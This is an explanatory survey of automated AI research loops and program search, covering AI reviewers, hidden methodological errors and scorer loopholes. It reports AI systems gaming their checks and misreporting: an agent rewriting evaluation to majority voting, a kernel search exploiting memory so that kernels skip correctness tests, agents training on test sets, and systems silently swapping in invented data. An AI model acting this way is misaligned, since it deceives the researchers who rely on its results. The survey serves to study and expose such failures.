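| Automated Reviewer, 2025 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.17 |

The false positive rate is the share of rejected papers that the reviewer would accept, and the false negative rate is the share of accepted papers that it would reject. Balanced accuracy weights the two kinds of error equally. On the 2025 papers, the model and the humans have the same balanced accuracy because the model's false positive rate equals the humans' false negative rate, and vice versa.

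Sakana AI summed up these results with the statement that the Automated Reviewer "matches human performance". That holds for balanced accuracy, but the difference in error rates matters a great deal when good papers are rare. Suppose the conference would accept one paper in ten. Using the 2025 figures, the share of the reviewer's accepted papers that deserve it is

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.83}{0.10 \times 0.83 + 0.90 \times 0.52} \approx 0.15.$$

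If 100 of 1,000 papers are good, the reviewer accepts 83 of them and 468 of the other 900, so only about 15% of the papers it accepts are good. With human error rates, the share is about 24%. In Lu and colleagues' 2025 sample, the conference had accepted 44% of the papers, which raises the reviewer's share to 56%. Its acceptances therefore look more reliable in that test than they would be for a system that mostly writes weak papers.

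A stricter threshold would reduce false positives but increase false negatives. It wouldn't change the reviewer's ability to rank papers. Given one accepted and one rejected paper from 2025, the reviewer ranks the accepted one higher about 65% of the time, the same as humans. This limits what its score can show about any single paper. Averages over many papers are less noisy, but they remain biased if the reviewer systematically gives higher scores for something other than good science.

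### Newer models and longer searches

Lu and colleagues used the Automated Reviewer to compare papers written with models released between 2023 and 2025. Papers by newer models scored higher, and the models' release dates explained about half of the variation in scores ($R^2 = 0.517$). They then varied the number of nodes in the search tree, with 30 papers at each setting. Average scores rose with more nodes but stayed between about 3.2 and 4.0 on the ten-point scale.

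The Automated Reviewer's scores probably do follow both trends. The link with release date is far too strong to be chance, and 30 papers per budget is a reasonable sample. The search also doesn't use the Automated Reviewer to choose nodes, so the system was not directly optimising for its scores.

It is less certain whether the science improved. A newer model writes clearer text, knows more about what a conference paper should contain, and makes better figures. A longer search produces more results and ablations. These could all raise a paper's score even if its central experiment is no better. The model comparison also fits one line through papers from both versions of the AI Scientist, so changes to the system may account for part of the trend. Sakana AI calls the result a "clear scaling law", but that term usually refers to a relationship with a measured quantity such as computing power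 or the amount of training data. Release dates reflect many changes at once and don't show which of them helped.

The evidence would be more convincing if humans had scored some of the same papers without knowing which model wrote them, or if somebody had counted the errors in the code. Such a check matters because reviewers can't see some faults from the text alone, including the most serious one that Yamada and colleagues found in the workshop paper, which was in its data.

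### Convincing papers without experiments

In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested how AI reviewers respond to papers with no research behind them. They took some of the AI Scientist's writing prompts, removed the experiments, and had GPT-5 invent the results and plots. Some papers reported spectacular gains. Others compared the method only with weak competitors, added impressive-looking but meaningless statistics, contained a proof with a hidden gap, or relied on polished presentation. A final group combined all five strategies.

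Jiang and colleagues had the papers reviewed by o3, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, which is the model behind the Automated Reviewer. They first had the models score 200 real ICLR submissions, then set two thresholds. The stricter one matched the conference's acceptance rate of about 32%, and at the slightly lower one a paper had an even chance of human acceptance. Papers with spectacular invented gains passed the stricter threshold 67% of the time and the lower one 82% of the time. Papers that used the least successful strategy, choosing weak competitors, still passed the stricter threshold 32% of the time, about as often as real submissions.

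The reviewers sometimes raised concerns about a paper's integrity but recommended acceptance anyway. o3 raised such concerns in 26 to 51% of the papers, depending on the strategy, but o4-mini did so in only 2 to 8%. When o4-mini did raise a concern, it still gave an accepting score at least half of the time.

Asking the models to look for fabrication did not solve the problem. On a mixture of 50 real and 50 invented papers, this instruction raised the share with at least one warning from 57% to 86%, but the share accepted at the stricter threshold also rose, from 28% to 44%. o3 was the best at distinguishing real papers from invented ones, with 67% accuracy compared with 50% for guessing. When asked only to detect fabrication, it flagged 98% of the invented papers but also 84% of the real ones.

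The AI Scientist runs its experiments, so these acceptance rates do not apply to it directly. Jiang and colleagues also used a different prompt and a panel of single reviews, whereas the Automated Reviewer combines five reviews. The result still weakens the argument from rising scores, because models of the same kind, including the one used in the Automated Reviewer, gave high scores to papers that contain no evidence.

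Smaller errors are closer to what the AI Scientist produces. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, made small changes to nearly 150 real papers so that the results no longer supported the conclusions. In one paper, they changed a claim to beat earlier speech models and text-only systems into a claim to beat all existing models. In another, they lowered a score in a table but left the conclusions that depended on it unchanged. For comparison, they made harmless changes, such as replacing American spelling with British. They measured how much each review's score, tone and attention to soundness changed.

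The faulty logic had no significant effect on the reviews produced by a range of automatic systems. The changes were small, and human reviewers would miss some of them too, but they resemble the false claim in *DualScale Diffusion* of improvement on all datasets. A reviewer that misses such claims can't be used to tell whether newer versions of the AI Scientist make fewer of them.

*LLM-REVal* (2025) cites earlier work with similar results, in which AI reviewers gave high scores to papers with little substance. That work also found that the reviewers may put too much weight on limitations that authors disclose. If so, a system that admits the weaknesses in its papers could score worse than one that hides them.

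Using several models as reviewers may help, since they do not fully agree. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025) describes a conference where GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 reviewed the submissions. The organisers had adjusted the models' instructions so that their scores would match human scores on ICLR papers. The average correlation between two models' scores was 0.48, so a paper's score depended a lot on which model read it. Human experts then reviewed the 79 papers with an average score of at least 4.0, without seeing the AI reviews, and the organisers used both sets of reviews to decide which papers to accept. Invented references are easier to find with a dedicated search than with a general review, and a separate check estimated that only 44% of submissions had none.

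### The Agentic Scientist

In October 2026, Sakana AI released the next system. Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026) write in *The Agentic Scientist* that autonomous research agents have a "limited 'ideation radius'", meaning they consider too narrow a range of ideas, and tend towards "myopic hill-climbing", meaning they keep making whatever small change raises the score next. The paper describes such an agent as, at worst, just a flexible way to tune hyperparameters.

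The new system starts with a program to improve, a test program that scores candidates, and preferably a separate test for the final winner. Several workers then search in parallel. In each cycle, one agent reads the worker's history and the conclusions shared by the others, but is not allowed to run anything. It must write a hypothesis that an experiment could disprove, a plan, and a list of criteria called a rubric. A second agent carries out the plan and can make several attempts. A candidate becomes the worker's new best program only if it is correct and scores higher. The system separately checks whether the candidate meets the rubric, so a high score alone doesn't count as a successful test of the idea.

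The shared memory can spread false conclusions as well as good ones. To limit this, the system can optionally archive the notes at regular intervals and continue with an empty memory and the best program so far. This could stop a rule such as "mirroring hurts" from restricting the search, but the system might then repeat failures that are no longer in its memory.

After the search, the system tests the winning program against new baselines and ablations, each limited to a single change. The writing agent must link every claim in the paper to its source in the results, and another agent looks for numbers and conclusions that don't match the results. These checks target the kind of error the first AI Scientist made in *DualScale Diffusion*.

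Lange and colleagues ran 70 projects on five tasks and scored the resulting papers with the Automated Reviewer. Papers from newer models again tended to score higher, and the trend was clearer among Claude models than GPT models. This time, every project on a task used the same test program, which gave a measure of success independent of the reviewer. The correlation between performance and review score, both ranked within each task, was 0.44. The association was positive on four tasks and nearly absent on the fifth, which involved learned optimisers. The reviewer's scores therefore carry some information about results, but most of their variation has other causes. Lange and colleagues treat the scores as a proxy for how a reviewer would see the paper, not as evidence that its science is correct.

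They also used a development version to help write a paper on training neural networks without backpropagation, the standard method for computing weight changes. ALIFE 2026, an artificial-life conference, accepted the paper as a talk, with one strong accept, one weak accept and one weak reject. Unlike the 2025 workshop paper, this one was a collaboration in which people chose the topic and the benchmarks, moved the method to new tasks, and checked the code and references. Before submission, they deleted about 11% of the generated text and added new text equal to about 18% of its length. Their corrections included changing a claim that the method "significantly exceeds" a standard one to say that the two perform on par, and removing citations that did not support the text.

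One experiment suggests that the system can do more than tune settings. Its task was to improve Doc-to-LoRA, a Sakana method in which one network converts a document into small changes to a language model's weights. For long documents, the method makes a separate set of changes for each section, and the language model confuses facts from different sections. In a run with Claude Opus 5, redesigning the network or its training goals never brought accuracy above 51.7%. The system then tried using the question to decide which section's changes to apply, which raised accuracy to 90.8%, and two further changes raised it to 98.0%. The test used artificial documents with up to four planted facts, so the method may work less well on real ones.

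The search was more conventional when the task was to improve a program that trains a language model to solve mathematics problems. The best run raised validation accuracy from 52.7% to 71.9%. On test data, the best programs reached up to 68.0%, compared with 47.8% for the starting program, so most of the gain carried over to new problems. The gain came from combining techniques that other researchers had published and from better hyperparameters. One of the winning programs used such aggressive settings that training sometimes broke down when the researchers ran it again.

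Adding parallel workers did not reliably produce better ideas. Two workers matched the best score of a single worker in less than half the time, but four workers did no better than two. Lange and colleagues suspect that larger groups converge on similar small improvements. Sharing memory made the search faster and helped the weaker worker catch up, but it did not significantly change the best final score. With three runs per version, the experiment could have detected only a large difference.

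The agent also found a way to raise the score without improving the training. In two of three runs with the model Kimi K3, it changed the program to generate several answers to each validation problem and take the most common one, whereas the baseline gave one answer per problem. The agent's task was to find a better training method, but its instructions did not forbid changes to the evaluation, and no rubric item covered them. The inflated scores passed the test program and the rubric checks, and the researchers discovered the change only when they inspected the programs by hand.

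## A controlled test for hidden errors of method

The reviewers of the 2025 workshop paper could not see that its test data overlapped with its training data, because the fault was in the code. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) systematically tested the second AI Scientist and a similar system, Agent Laboratory, for four such errors: choosing easy benchmarks (datasets on which researchers compare methods), letting test data leak into training, reporting only the more flattering metric, and using test scores to decide which result to report.

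### Agent Laboratory

*Agent Laboratory* (Schmidgall, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant for researchers who already have an idea. Language models in the roles of PhD student, postdoc, engineer and professor search the literature, agree on a plan, prepare the data, run the experiments and write a report. A person can comment after each stage or let the system run alone. With GPT-4o, a project took about 20 minutes and cost $2.33.

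The research loop runs during the experiment stage. The software keeps a collection of the best programs so far, two by default. In each turn it picks one at random, and a language model edits some lines or rewrites the whole program. If the new version runs, another model reads the research plan, the code and the printed output, and scores the program from 0 to 1. A program that scores high enough enters the collection. The first model also writes a reflection on how to improve the code and reads it in later turns.

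Another model scores drafts of the report, using a version of the reviewer from the first AI Scientist. It gave the finished reports scores averaging 6.1 out of 10, while ten PhD students who read the same reports gave them scores averaging 3.8.

### A task with no published answers

Luo and colleagues invented a task called symbolic pattern reasoning. Each example is a sequence of symbols, each with one of four shapes and one of four colours. A hidden rule determines whether the correct label is "accept" or "reject". The rule combines several conditions, all of which must hold. A condition can concern the number of times a shape occurs, the colour at a certain position, whether a count is odd or even, or which of two shapes comes first.

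Suppose the rule is "exactly three triangles, and the fourth symbol is red". The sequence green triangle, blue square, yellow triangle, red circle, blue triangle gets the label "accept". If the circle is blue, the label is "reject". The system gets labelled sequences but not the rule, and has to train a program that labels new sequences correctly.

A language model's training text may include which methods work well on a familiar dataset, or even some of the answers. The model might also choose a dataset just because it is famous. Researchers can rule out both problems by making up new rules and data for the test. They then also know how well a perfect method would do, and can change one feature of the data at a time.

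### Choosing benchmarks

For the first test, the researchers made 20 datasets of increasing difficulty, each with a more complex rule, more kinds of symbols or longer sequences than the one before. They gave the datasets random five-letter names, shuffled the list for every run, and asked each system to choose four. They ran each system 1,000 times with only the names and 1,000 times with a supposed best score from earlier work beside each name. These scores were higher for the easier datasets. They stopped each run once the system had chosen.

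Agent Laboratory chose benchmarks in 945 of the runs with scores, and it took the first four on the list in 779 of those (82.4%). Without scores, it did so in 79.6% of its selections. A random choice of four datasets would match those four about once in 4,845 tries. Because the list was in random order, this pattern did not favour easy datasets. In ordinary use, though, the order might come from a search engine, whose ranking would then in effect determine which datasets are used to test the method.

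The AI Scientist named its benchmarks in only about a third of its research ideas, although the prompt asked for them. The past scores strongly affected which ones it chose:

| Difficulty | Easy | Moderate | Standard | Hard | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share without past scores | 18.0% | 17.9% | 22.6% | 18.2% | 23.3% |
| Share with past scores | 47.1% | 16.4% | 11.5% | 9.0% | 15.9% |

This makes the tests easier, but the AI Scientist chose the benchmarks before it ran any experiments. That differs from the usual kind of cherry-picking, in which researchers try many datasets and report the ones where their method did best. The system may have treated high past scores as a sign of a well-established benchmark. The prompt may also have contributed, because it asked the system to explain how the benchmarks fit "your algorithm's strengths".

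### Peeking at test data

In the second test, Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the labels, either in all the data or only in the validation and test data. A program that had learned the rule perfectly would then match 80% or 70% of the test labels. A score well above this ceiling would suggest that the program had somehow used the test labels. The researchers did not tell the systems about the flipped labels. The prompt presented the ceiling as the best earlier score and asked for an improvement, which no sound method could reliably achieve.

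Each system had 20 runs, five for each combination of noise level and affected data. Agent Laboratory exceeded the ceiling once, scoring 71% when the ceiling was 70%, in a run that used only part of the dataset. In another run it invented a dataset, and the reason recorded in the log was faster training or prototyping. Neither run's paper mentioned the change. Many of the other runs were weak, with seven of the 20 scoring below 54%, when guessing would give 50%.

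The AI Scientist scored at or below the ceiling in 15 runs. In the other five, it used a smaller sample or invented new data, and it sometimes left this out of its papers. One of these runs scored 80.3% against a ceiling of 80%, but the other four scored between 97.5% and 100%. A smaller sample of the original data would still contain wrong labels, so scores this high probably came from invented data with no wrong labels. Someone who read only the paper could mistake them for excellent results on the original benchmark.

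Luo and colleagues conclude that neither system peeked at the test data. Kasirzadeh said in a talk about the study, *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, that peeking did occur, but the paper's results do not support that. Some later agents did peek. *BAITBENCH* (2026) cites results from PostTrainBench, in which coding agents try to improve a small language model and have access to a program that scores it on the test set. Some of them trained the model on the test set.

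### Choosing a metric

The third test needed two metrics that were equally reasonable. The researchers therefore invented two kinds of weighted accuracy. Shape-weighted accuracy (SWA) gives more weight to sequences with more different shapes:

$$\mathrm{SWA} = \frac{\sum_i C_s(S_i)\,\mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i]}{\sum_i C_s(S_i)}$$

Here $C_s(S_i)$ is the number of different shapes in sequence $S_i$, from 1 to 4. The term $\mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i]$ is 1 if the predicted label $\hat{y}_i$ matches the given label $y_i$, and 0 otherwise. So a sequence with four shapes counts four times as much as a sequence with one. Colour-weighted accuracy (CWA) weights each sequence by its number of different colours instead.

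They then mislabelled 30% of the test sequences that contained all four shapes, which lowers SWA more than CWA. In other runs they did the same to sequences with all four colours, which lowers CWA more. With a simple baseline program, the two metrics differed by 3.4 points in the first case and 5.0 in the second. A system that reported only the higher score would choose CWA in the first case and SWA in the second.

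Neither system followed this pattern. The table shows how many runs out of 20 reported each metric, with both kinds of wrong labels combined:

| System | Metric listed first in the prompt | Both | SWA only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | SWA | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Agent Laboratory | CWA | 17 | 3 | 0 |
| AI Scientist | SWA | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| AI Scientist | CWA | 13 | 0 | 7 |

When the prompt listed SWA first, Agent Laboratory reported only SWA, even in the ten runs where the wrong labels lowered SWA more than CWA. In the logs, it made this choice while planning, before it had any results. When CWA came first, it usually reported both. In the three exceptions, it reported only SWA, which was the more flattering metric each time, but three runs are weak evidence of deliberate selection.

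The AI Scientist reported neither metric in 16 of its 40 runs. It instead used measures such as the F1 score (another summary of correct and incorrect labels), the training loss, or a metric of its own. Readers cannot compare these results with earlier scores, and training loss does not measure performance on new data.

### Choosing the result to report

The fourth test examined how each system chooses among its own candidates. Luo and colleagues collected 20 projects on a version of the task without wrong labels. From each project they took five candidates, ranked from candidate 1, which had the best training, validation and test results, to candidate 5, which had the worst. They then made a second version of each set in which they reversed only the test scores, so that candidate 1 had the worst test score and candidate 5 the best.

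They gave both versions to the part of each system that selects candidates, ten times per project, for 200 choices per version. If that part relied only on training and validation scores, reversing the test scores would not affect its choices.

| Candidate | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist, original | AI Scientist, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
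| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The AI Scientist never chose candidate 5 in the original version, but chose it about half the time when it had the best test score. Agent Laboratory still chose candidate 1 most often, though much less than in the original version. Agent Laboratory's scorer judges each candidate separately, partly on how well it follows the plan. The AI Scientist compares all five at once, which may make a high test score stand out more.

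The paper's significance tests treat the 200 choices as independent, although they come from only 20 projects. This overstates the certainty, but a change from 0% to 49% would be very unlikely to be chance even with only 20 independent choices. The smaller change in Agent Laboratory would be less certain.

The reversed candidates also look suspicious. A careful researcher might avoid a program with the best validation score and the worst test score because it may have a bug. This could explain some of the choices against candidate 1, but not the choice of candidate 5, whose scores are just as inconsistent.

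The experiment shows that test scores influence the choice, but it does not measure how much this inflates the results in real papers. The inflation depends on the number of test examples. If 12 programs all had a true accuracy of 80% and made independent errors, the best score would be about 0.65 points too high on 10,000 test examples and about 4.6 points too high on 200. Programs tested on the same examples share many errors, so the real inflation would be smaller. A system that shrinks the dataset to save time therefore increases the inflation.

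### Why an honest model would make the same error

This fault does not require dishonesty from the language model. Agent Laboratory's instructions call for a single program that runs every planned experiment, and the scorer receives everything the program prints. If the plan includes a final test, that output will normally contain the test score. The scorer is asked to judge how well the program followed the plan and whether it "got the proper output". Its prompt contains no instruction to ignore test results, so a model that follows the prompt faithfully may well count a high test score in a program's favour. In another prompt, the model is asked for ways to improve "generalization on the test set".

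An honest write-up would not solve the problem either. The model that writes the report receives one program and its results, without the rejected candidates and their scores. It can report the program's test accuracy correctly, but that number will still be too high on average because the system used it to choose the program. The model can't warn readers about this if it isn't told how the system made the choice.

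The remedy is to keep the test data out of the selection step. Schmidgall and colleagues did this when they tried the same search method on ten Kaggle contests. They set aside 20% of the training data, chose between programs by their accuracy on that part, and scored only the final program on Kaggle's test data. In Luo and colleagues' study, the systems were told in the prompt that the test labels were withheld, but their programs still calculated test accuracy, so the programs must have had access to the labels in some form.

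The AI Scientist repeats runs with new seeds but on the same test data, so the repeats cannot correct for a program that happens to suit those examples. The warning about validation loss that codepointer found in the selection prompt may make this problem worse by giving test scores more influence.

### Finding the errors afterwards

Luo and colleagues then tested whether another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect the four errors. For each error they assembled 200 projects from the two systems, half with the error and half without, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The model examined each project twice, once with only the finished paper and once with the paper, the code and the trace log (the full record of what the system did).

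| Error | Accuracy with paper alone | Accuracy with paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark choice | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misuse of metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selection on test data | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% |

The logs and code clearly help, but the comparison partly reflects how the researchers created the examples. Data leakage and misuse of metrics were rare or absent in the real projects, so the researchers planted these errors by hand. For data leakage, they changed the code so that the training data included the test data, and altered the logs to match. They do not mention changing the paper. If they left it unchanged, no reader could have found the planted error there.

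The published prompt for detecting selection on test data lists the signs of this error but ends with the wrong question, whether the paper involves data leakage. If the researchers used the prompt in this form, a clearer question might have raised the 70.0% accuracy.

Even with the logs and code, the detector wrongly flagged 30% of the projects without the error and caught 78% of those with it. At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 papers had an error, it would flag about 78 of them and about 270 of the other 900. This could help an editor decide which papers to examine first, but someone would still have to check each one.

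Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require the logs and code for AI-generated research. Few seem to have followed this advice. Mo (2026) writes in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* that no major journal requires authors to submit such logs. The requirement would work only if the logs were complete, because a system that discards failed runs without recording them leaves no evidence of how many candidates it tried.

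### Older models and a single task

The study covers two systems, both using models that are now well out of date. The researchers had to replace the AI Scientist's original coding model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with o3-mini because Anthropic had retired it. All the experiments used one artificial task, and the systems might choose benchmarks or metrics differently on familiar data. How often these systems made each error is therefore a poor guide to current agents. Selection on test data is more likely to persist, since a newer model in the same software would still receive the test scores. The Agentic Scientist addresses this fault by running a separate test on the final winner, if the user supplies one.

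Newer agents also choose which results to report in other fields. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) examines agents that analyse social-science data. One agent, whose prompt encouraged a pro-immigration conclusion, tried six analyses of how immigration relates to support for government help for the unemployed. All six showed a negative relationship, and the agent reported a negative result despite the prompt. But the agents in the study chose statistically significant analyses more often than non-significant ones, so their reported results looked stronger than the data justified.

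*Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) used simulated data to test how well four agents could judge whether a forecasting model would beat a benchmark. When there was no real effect, all four reported success more often than a conventional statistical test did. After the researchers adjusted for this difference in false positives, none of the three commercial agents was clearly better than the conventional test at detecting real effects, and the fourth, which used an open-weight model, was worse.

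## Program search with an automatic scorer

The selection errors in the last section arose because a language model had to judge programs from a mixture of plans, code and printed results. In another family of loops, the scorer is a program. These loops produce programs, or objects that those programs build, such as formulas or geometric arrangements, rather than papers.

### FunSearch and the cap set problem

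Google DeepMind introduced FunSearch, an influential loop of this kind, in December 2023. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, used it to find large cap sets.

The cap set problem concerns vectors whose entries are all 0, 1 or 2. They are added entry by entry modulo 3, so 1 + 2 = 0. A cap set is a collection in which no three different vectors add up to the zero vector. In two dimensions, 00, 01, 10 and 11 form a cap set. Adding 22 would break the rule, since 00 + 11 + 22 = 00. Mathematicians know the largest possible size only up to six dimensions. In eight dimensions there are 6,561 vectors, which form far too many collections to check them all.

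People write most of the program, called the skeleton, in advance. It starts with an empty set and keeps adding the highest-priority vector that doesn't break the rule. The language model writes only the short function that assigns the priorities. The scorer runs the program and returns the size of the set.

The record is a database of programs and their scores. The software discards any program that crashes, takes too long or returns an invalid set, and stores the rest. It divides the database into islands, separate populations that all start from the same simple program. New programs stay on the island their parents came from, so the descendants of one early success can't immediately fill the whole database. Every four hours, the software empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each from the best program on a randomly chosen surviving island.

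Each prompt contains two programs from one island. To choose them, the software groups programs that have identical scores on every input, and picks group $i$ with probability

$$P_i = \frac{\exp(s_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j/T)},$$

where $s_i$ is the group's score and a smaller $T$ favours high scores more strongly. Within a group, it favours shorter programs.

FunSearch found a cap set of 512 vectors in eight dimensions, where the previous record was 496. Only four of 140 runs found one that large, and each run used about a million proposals from a small, fast language model. The researchers also improved a lower bound on how quickly cap sets can grow with the dimension. One program raised it from 2.2180 to 2.2184. When they read the program's code, they noticed that it treated the entries symmetrically in four groups of three. They then restricted the search to symmetric solutions and reached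 2.2202. The best upper bound they cite is 2.756, so the true value could be much higher.

### One turn of the loop

A small example in four dimensions shows how a turn works. The programs are invented, but the scores are what the skeleton would produce if it took tied vectors in numerical order. The database supplies two programs, and the software numbers them from worse to better and adds an empty third function:

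```
def priority_v0(v):        # stored score: 16
    return 0

def priority_v1(v):        # stored score: 18
    return v[2] == (v[0]**2 + v[1]**2) % 3

def priority_v2(v):
```

The first program has no preferences, and the skeleton ends up with the 16 vectors that contain only 0s and 1s. The second prefers vectors whose third entry equals the sum of the squares of the first two. The language model continues the series:

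```
def priority_v2(v):
    return any(v) and v[3]**2 % 3 == (v[0]**2 + v[1]**2 + v[2]**2) % 3
```

This version extends the sum of squares to all four entries, and `any(v)` excludes the zero vector. It scores 20, the largest possible size in four dimensions. The software stores it, and later prompts will often include it as the better of the two examples.

Suppose the model had left out `any(v)`. The zero vector would go into the set first and rule out half of the 20 good vectors, because any vector, its opposite and the zero vector add up to zero. The final score would be 16, the same as for the program with no preferences. FunSearch would group the two programs together and favour the shorter one, so the better idea might never appear in a prompt again. The record would not show that adding one condition to it would give the best possible answer.

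### What AlphaEvolve changed

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch. These are the main differences:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Part that changes | One Python function, up to 20 lines | Whole files in any language, up to hundreds of lines |
| Time to score a candidate | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many processors |
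| Proposals needed | Millions | Thousands |
| Language models | Small | The strongest available, at first Gemini 2.0 Flash and Pro |
| Prompt | Earlier programs | Earlier programs, scores, outputs, instructions and literature |
| Metrics | One | Several |

AlphaEvolve puts each program's score beside it in the prompt. In one image classification example, an earlier program has an accuracy of 0.796 and the current one 0.862. The language model first writes that the network is too small and needs protection against overfitting, then writes a diff, a list of passages to replace and their replacements, that enlarges the network and adds weight decay.

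For many mathematical problems, the candidate is a program that searches for an answer rather than one that constructs the answer directly. The program is given the best object found so far and a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve it. One call to a language model can therefore lead to millions of trials that each take little compute.

Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. In 11 dimensions, it fitted 593 non-overlapping spheres around a central sphere of the same size, all touching it, which is one more than the previous record. It also found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method. Other methods already used fewer than 49, but they can't be applied recursively to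 larger matrices, where the saving is useful.

A scheduling rule from AlphaEvolve recovers on average 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. Another rule made an operation used to train Gemini 23% faster and shortened the whole training by 1%. AlphaEvolve also made one version of FlashAttention, a central computation in language models, 32% faster. When the researchers always gave the model the initial program instead of stored programs, it did clearly worse on both the matrix and the sphere problem.

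Google DeepMind's May overview, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), describes how the system's uses have spread to other sciences. AlphaEvolve improved a program that corrects DNA sequencing errors, which cut errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%. It raised the share of cases in which a neural network finds a workable power grid plan from 14% to over 88%. It also designed quantum circuits with a tenth of the previous error and improved lower bounds for Ramsey numbers in combinatorics.

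Some of the mathematical records have since been beaten. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes one problem about how flat a certain kind of curve can be. AlphaEvolve raised the lower bound from 0.8892 to 0.8962 in a quick experiment, two mathematicians reached 0.9016 with another method, and a longer AlphaEvolve run then reached 0.961. The arrangement of 593 spheres was still the record when the paper was written in November 2025, and the known upper bound was 868. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

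### What the database remembers

A program database stores code, scores and sometimes the program's output, but it leaves out most of the reasoning behind them. In AlphaEvolve's published outline of the loop, the last step stores the new program and its results, but not the explanation that the model wrote before the diff. That reasoning is kept only if the model also puts it in a code comment. AlphaEvolve can store useful instructions for the model in a second database, but these are general advice and don't explain why a particular program failed.

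The database also leaves out most failures. FunSearch discards incorrect programs, and *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes a version of AlphaEvolve that returns only the top-ranked correct programs to the database. Having no written conclusions protects the loop from repeating false ones like "mirroring hurts". But with most failures unrecorded, the model may try the same bad idea many times.

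*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) measured this repetition in 121 runs of four similar systems. In a typical run, about 30% of the added lines were identical to lines that an earlier edit in the same line of descent had deleted. These lines typically came back only five steps after they were deleted. Some of this repetition may be harmless, since a common line of code can disappear and return for unrelated reasons. But the share of repeated lines rose over time in 118 of the 121 runs, which suggests that the systems increasingly repeated earlier attempts.

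Much of the effort in these runs also went into small adjustments. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and tuned their numerical settings with a standard method, using only 24 evaluations per program. In 13 of 15 cases, the result matched or beat the best program from the entire run. Larger changes to the algorithm were more likely to raise the score, but the systems made them less often.

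### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, Sakana AI released the AI CUDA Engineer, a loop for writing faster kernels. Kernels are the small programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on a graphics processor. The loop translated operations from PyTorch, a machine-learning library, into Nvidia's CUDA language and then searched for faster versions. The scorer compared each kernel's output with PyTorch's and measured its speed. Sakana claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times.

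Outsiders could test the claim because Sakana had published the kernels. According to the TechCrunch report *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training* (2025), users on X quickly found that the system did not produce the claimed speedup, and one measured a threefold slowdown. Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, traced the problem to a subtle bug in Sakana's code.

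Sakana then confirmed that some kernels had passed without a real test. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), an article on the website Hackster, quotes the company as saying that the search had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that sometimes let kernels skip the correctness check. A scorer can have such a flaw if it computes the correct answer first and leaves it in memory. A kernel that allocates memory for its output may then receive the same block, with the answer already in it. The kernel can pass without computing anything, and so run very fast.

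In the statement, Sakana also mentioned other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. According to the text preserved in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer*, Sakana said it had closed many of the loopholes and was revising its paper. It wrote, "We deeply apologize for our oversight to our readers."

The revision appeared in September 2025 under a new title, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran an updated system on 200 tasks from KernelBench, the benchmark behind the original claims, and measured an average speed-up of 3.13 times. The average fell to 1.49 times when they excluded nearly 90 tasks as flawed.

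Two of their examples show how a task can be flawed even when the memory check works. In the first, a kernel multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere off the diagonal. The kernel multiplies each row by one number and is 51 times as fast as PyTorch's version, which does a full matrix multiplication, mostly with zeros. Lange and colleagues list this as cheating, but the method is sound and the flaw is the slow baseline.

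The second task is a long calculation with a softmax near the end, an operation that turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1. Here the list has only one number, so the share is always 1, whatever the earlier steps produce. The kernel writes in this constant and applies the two simple steps that follow the softmax, without using the results of the earlier steps. It is 124 times as fast as PyTorch. Its output is correct on this task, but it contains no faster method for doing the calculation.

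The new benchmark tests kernels with several input sizes and starting values. The best speed-ups on its tasks were about 2.5 times. Some kernels, including one for layer normalisation (a common step in neural networks), were fast only for the input size used in the search. Kernels from the old archive still need checking too. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compares new kernels with ones from Sakana's archive of about 30,000. For each problem, the researchers started with the fastest kernel that the archive listed as correct and moved down the list until they found one that neither exploited the test nor simply called PyTorch.

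### Why search finds gaps in a scorer

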